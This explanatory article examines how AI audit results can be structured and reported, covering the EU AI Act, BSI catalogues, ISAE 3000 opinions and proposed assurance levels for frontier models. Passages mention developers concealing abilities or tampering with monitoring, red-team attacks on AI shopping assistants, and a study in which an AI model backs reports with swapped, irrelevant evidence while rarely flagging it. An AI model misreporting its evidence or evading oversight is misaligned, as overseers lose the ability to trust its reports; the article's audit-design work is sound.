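The differences in error rates between the two gender groups range from 0.006 to 0.04, where zero would be ideal. The company decides for itself whether that is negligible. Without a threshold, the report gives no verdict for the regulator to agree or disagree with.

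The process checks are also hard to summarise. The company answered yes to 32, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. The yes answers make up 38 per cent of all the checks, or 52 per cent of those that apply. On reproducibility, the company gave five answers of each kind, yet the page lists ten criteria as not fully met, presumably because the software included the "not applicable" answers. The company fills in the checklist itself, so a yes is only the company's claim until somebody else has seen the documents.

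AI Verify gives no overall verdict for a principle. That is reasonable for a company looking for its own gaps, but a regulator needs one. With an invented threshold of 80 per cent accuracy, the robustness result could look like this at four depths:

| Depth | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Focus area | Safety and resilience: fail |
| Principle | Robustness: fail |
| Test | Accuracy on altered data: 26 per cent, threshold at least 80 per cent. Fail |
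| Record | Model file, test data, type and strength of the alterations, script, every single answer |

The regulator can stop at the third row, which is where the engineer starts.

### What the AI Act requires on paper

In the EU, a model that decides who gets a loan counts as a high-risk system. Annex IV of the AI Act lists what its provider must put into the technical documentation, including the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. The provider must also include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so the regulator can see who vouches for the results.

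Authorities can demand this documentation, and the provider has to keep it for ten years. A bank that buys the model gets less, but Article 15 requires the provider to declare the model's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act therefore already provides for different levels of detail for different readers, although it doesn't require the information to be arranged in a tree.

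A declared figure can be true but useless. If 920 out of 1,000 borrowers repay their loans, a program that approves everybody is right 92 per cent of the time. To guard against this, Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate and to state the accuracy for particular groups as well as overall. A bank that sees only the instructions should ask for the same explanation.

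The invented pedestrian detector is a special case, because the Act leaves most of its requirements for cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish the standards describing how providers can comply.

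As of December 2026, the committee still has a lot to do:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, harmonised since October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, German comment period ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, German comment period ended on 7 October |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first standard supporting the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, its status as a harmonised standard dates from 14 October and brings a legal presumption of compliance. The standard covers duties about how a company organises its work. In a tree, it can support the branch on quality management, but it does not show that a credit model is accurate. The auditor should mark such a branch "presumed to comply" so that readers don't mistake it for a test result.

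Outsiders can't easily see how these standards are developed. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the European Commission to address this. Even the drafts cost money to read. DIN, the German standards institute, charges at least 173.40 euros for its *AI Risk Management* (2026) and 105.20 euros for the part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on human oversight. If a leaf gives only the number of a standard, most members of the public won't be able to find out what the auditor checked, so the auditor should explain each criterion in plain words.

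### AIC4: a report for customers

BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, known as AIC4, is for a third kind of reader, a company that rents an AI service and can't inspect the provider's safeguards itself. An auditor inspects them and writes a report, which the customer uses for its own risk analysis. The catalogue is voluntary. It extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security, so a customer normally needs an audit report for each.

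BSI doesn't choose the auditors, and it doesn't receive or review their reports. It warns that the existence of a report doesn't show that a service is robust or accurate enough for a particular use, and that the customer bears any remaining risk. It recommends asking for reports at the start and then regularly, for instance every year.

The criteria on explainability show why the customer has to read more than the verdict. The provider analyses whether its service needs to explain its decisions, and takes measures only if it does. Both a provider that builds a detailed explanation tool and one that concludes in a memo that nobody needs explanations could pass. BSI therefore wants the report to include the need the provider identified, the measures it took and their limits.

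AIC4 lists bias as a topic but covers it only where it affects information security, so a bank can't use an AIC4 report to show that a credit model treats women fairly.

The type of audit also matters. According to BDO's *BSI C5*, an audit firm's overview, a Type 1 report on C5 assesses the design of the safeguards, and a Type 2 report assesses how well they worked over a period. Suppose a provider requires two people to approve every update of a model. A Type 1 auditor would check whether this rule makes sense and fits the risk. A Type 2 auditor would also pick some of the year's updates and look for both signatures. BSI allows similar audits for AIC4. Each process check in the tree should be labeled with its audit type, because "pass" could otherwise refer to either one.

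heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that BSI has renewed C5. BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues. In July 2026 it published a draft with a wider scope, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), and took comments until 31 August. In its notice *A5* (2026), the security consultancy usd describes the first criteria as a baseline that doesn't depend on the technology or its use. An auditor will therefore still need thresholds for each system.

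### What the auditor's opinion means

A5 takes its audit method from C5 and from ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for audits of anything other than past financial results. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes two levels of assurance. (The IAASB is the board that sets international auditing standards.)

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion: "In our opinion, the company's report on its credit model is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports what they noticed: "Nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the report is materially wrong."

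The second sentence is more reassuring if the auditor checked thoroughly. Suppose 25 of a company's 500 test records are wrong. An auditor who checks 10 records at random has a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the wrong ones. For an auditor who checks 60, the chance is about 4 per cent. If they found no errors, both auditors could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention, so the reader needs to know how many records they checked and how they chose them.

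ISAE 3000 also distinguishes direct engagements, in which the auditor measures the system, from attestation engagements, in which somebody else, usually the company, measures it and the auditor judges whether the reported results are right. A clean opinion from an attestation engagement can easily mislead a regulator, because it covers only the accuracy of the report. If a company reports that its credit model failed the robustness test with 26 per cent, and the auditor confirms the figure, the auditor can still give a clean opinion.

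Auditors have four standard opinions, which could apply to the credit model like this:

| Opinion | When auditors use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ("clean") | They found no material error | The company reports that robustness failed, and the auditor confirms it |
| Qualified | Something important is wrong or missing, but the rest is sound | The company's report is correct except for one wrong fairness result |
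| Adverse | Errors affect the report as a whole | The company reports passes in most branches, but the logs show failures |
| Disclaimer | They couldn't get enough evidence to conclude anything | The company refuses access to the model and the logs |

"Material" means important enough to affect a reader's decision. The standard's definition of an error includes omissions. If the audit criteria require a fairness test for every sensitive factor, a report that leaves out the test for race could be materially wrong even if every number in it is correct.

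If an auditor can't obtain enough evidence and a qualified opinion wouldn't be sufficient, the auditor must either refuse to give a conclusion, which is called a disclaimer, or withdraw. A disclaimer is therefore similar to the verdict "not tested" at the top of a tree, and is not a mild form of approval.

### Audits of the most capable models

Two levels of assurance may be too few for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose internal systems outsiders can hardly see. The four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 differ in length, access and price. The costs are loose estimates:

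| Level | Length and cost | A conclusion the auditor could draw | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | We repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs |
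| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | We can see all major training runs, and the computing records show no others above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Records from the hardware confirm that the company kept to the agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

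At the first level, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions wouldn't call the result an audit. They set this level as the minimum for all developers of such models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Someone comparing two companies should look at the level before the verdict. A company with a few criticisms at level 2 may be just as careful as one with a clean result at level 1, because its auditor had more chances to find problems.

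Brundage and colleagues also want the report to list everything the auditors left out and why. They might have lacked money, the risk might not have applied, or the company might have refused access. These reasons should have different consequences. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should hold it against the company, as financial auditors do. In a tree, anything marked "not tested" would need a reason beside it, with "access refused" treated as the most serious.

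The company may correct factual errors in a draft and respond to the findings. Its objections go into the record, with the auditors' answers where appropriate. The auditors should have no stake in the result. Even if their fee doesn't depend on the verdict, they may hope for the next contract, so Brundage and colleagues urge research into other ways of paying them.

A model can change within days of an audit, so the report should state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the model version and the safety settings. A conclusion should lapse when its conditions change. A tree makes it easier to see what has lapsed. If a developer replaces a filter against dangerous requests, the results of tests run with the old filter lapse, and the conclusions about the requirements above them may lapse too. A review of how the company handles complaints could stay valid. But Brundage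 and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new audit.

### How much of the tree to publish

Publishing the tree would let loan applicants notice that nobody tested the model for racial bias, and let researchers dispute the thresholds. Without publication, the public has to trust the company and an auditor the company probably paid.

The company has good reasons to object. A list of the attack tests a system failed could help attackers, and published test questions can end up in the training data of the next model. Some records contain personal data or trade secrets.

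AI Verify suggests that if publishing the factors behind a model's decisions would harm the company's intellectual property or security, the company can combine them into broader, less sensitive categories. For the sample credit model, this could turn "gender" and "race" into "personal characteristics", which would hide the two factors applicants most need to see. A company that groups factors should at least name any that the law protects.

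Brundage and colleagues propose a public version that summarizes the scope, assurance level and conclusions in a standard form. Relevant government bodies and employees outside the leadership could get a lightly redacted report. If the company writes the summary, the auditor confirms that it is fair, and an arbitrator settles disputes over what to remove.

Auditors need to see far more than the public does. To limit leaks, they could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with different people examining different parts. Software also exists that lets both sides keep their secrets during a test, but at the time of the proposal Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that weren't in use.

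A tree seems easy to redact, because the company can publish the upper levels and hide the records. But hiding a single leaf can give away its result. Suppose all children must pass, and the public version looks like this:

- Security: fail
  - Only authorised staff can change the model: pass
  - The system logs every decision: pass
  - (Test withheld for security reasons)

Anyone can work out that the withheld test failed, so an attacker learns that the system has a weakness. The company could delete the line, but then the parent's verdict would make no sense. If it also changed that verdict to a pass, the report would be false.

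The best solution is usually to repair the weakness and then publish the result, including the original failure and the date of the repair. If the repair takes too long, the company can withhold the verdict for the whole security branch, say publicly that it has done so, and give the regulator the full version. The public then has less information for a while but isn't misled. Requirements, thresholds and untested items are much less dangerous to publish than the details of an attack, so they should be public unless the company can name a specific harm.

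### When AI drafts the report

The 71 auditors in Park and colleagues' experiment with AI shopping assistants were students from a single course, and most had never done such work. They had 12 minutes to look for failures without AI help and 12 minutes with it. In the assisted part, one AI agent judged whether a failure had occurred, and another drafted the report.

The students submitted 160 reports when a draft was available, 150 of them unchanged. These reports were also longer, with a median of 52 words against 16, so a reader might think they were more careful. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about the report when working with AI.

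The draft may have been right, so an unedited report isn't necessarily bad. But the students also mostly agreed with the agent that judged failures. It flagged 275 of 310 attempts, and the students chose the same type of failure in 96 per cent of those cases and the same severity in 81 per cent. Some students complained that it flagged harmless behaviour.

The severity ratings are also confusing because many belong to attacks that failed. With AI help, the students rated 133 attempts as high or critical but finally judged only 51 attacks successful, so at least 82 of the serious ratings were for failed attacks. Without AI help, there were 35 such ratings and 11 successes, so the agents didn't create this problem. Perhaps the students were rating how bad a success would have been. A regulator who counted serious ratings would still get a far worse picture than one who counted successful attacks.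 A report should give a severity only for attacks that succeeded, or explain what the rating means for those that failed.

Professional auditors who have to sign their reports may be more careful than students in a classroom, but it would still be sensible to have them record their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Park and colleagues suggest that the record should show which parts an agent wrote and what the auditor accepted or changed.

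Checking that a report cites evidence isn't enough either. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had an AI model write 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, varying the kind of evidence it was given. Some of the evidence described what went on inside a second model as it processed the passage. In one version, Yoo secretly replaced this internal evidence with evidence from another passage.

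Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Of the 60 reports with swapped evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The model could still read the passage, so it reached sensible conclusions, but it supported them with irrelevant citations. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

Readers could not have detected the swapped evidence by counting citations. Reports with the right internal evidence cited 10.1 items on average, and those with the swapped evidence cited 9.7. Reports based only on evidence from the text cited 3.9, but reviewers found their claims better supported by the passage. The IAASB separates the quantity of evidence from its quality for this reason.

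Yoo used small models, and the reports were about interpreting policies, not testing a product, so the error rate may be very different in a real audit. The trick is still worth copying before an auditor lets an AI draft reports. The auditor can give it a log from the wrong system and check whether it flags the mismatch. Readers of a finished report can open a few evidence links and check that the system, version and test match the leaf.

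### Different ways into the same results

Park and colleagues also used a dashboard to show the students' results to four specialists who evaluate AI in online retail. The dashboard sorted the same attempts separately by attack strategy, type of failure and product. The specialists could open any category and go down to the original conversations. Where a student and the AI had disagreed, the dashboard showed both judgements.

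The four looked for different things. One started with the most common failures and asked whether the model was at fault or a filter was missing. Another focused on privacy, fairness and breaches of policy, which her team would escalate however rare they were. A third wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what "safety" included. The fourth put severity before frequency. One of them also complained about having to click through too many rows to find the success rates.

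This suggests that an audit shouldn't be tied to a single arrangement of its tests. The auditor can store each test once and let readers choose how to group them. For the pedestrian detector, a regulator would group the tests by duty, and an engineer by component, such as the camera, the neural network or the car's computer. A failed rain test would appear in both trees with the same result and supporting record. Only the tree of duties should show official verdicts at its upper levels, because the auditor chose the rules for summarizing results by duty. In the component tree, a "fail" for the camera might only mean that one of its twenty tests failed.

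Park and colleagues didn't compare their dashboard with a plain list, so the interviews can't show that the layers helped. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same forty results, one as a tree and the other as a list. Regulators would have to name the duties the company had violated, and engineers would have to find and repeat the failed tests. The researchers could count the mistakes and measure the time taken, and they should leave out a few tests to see which group notices.
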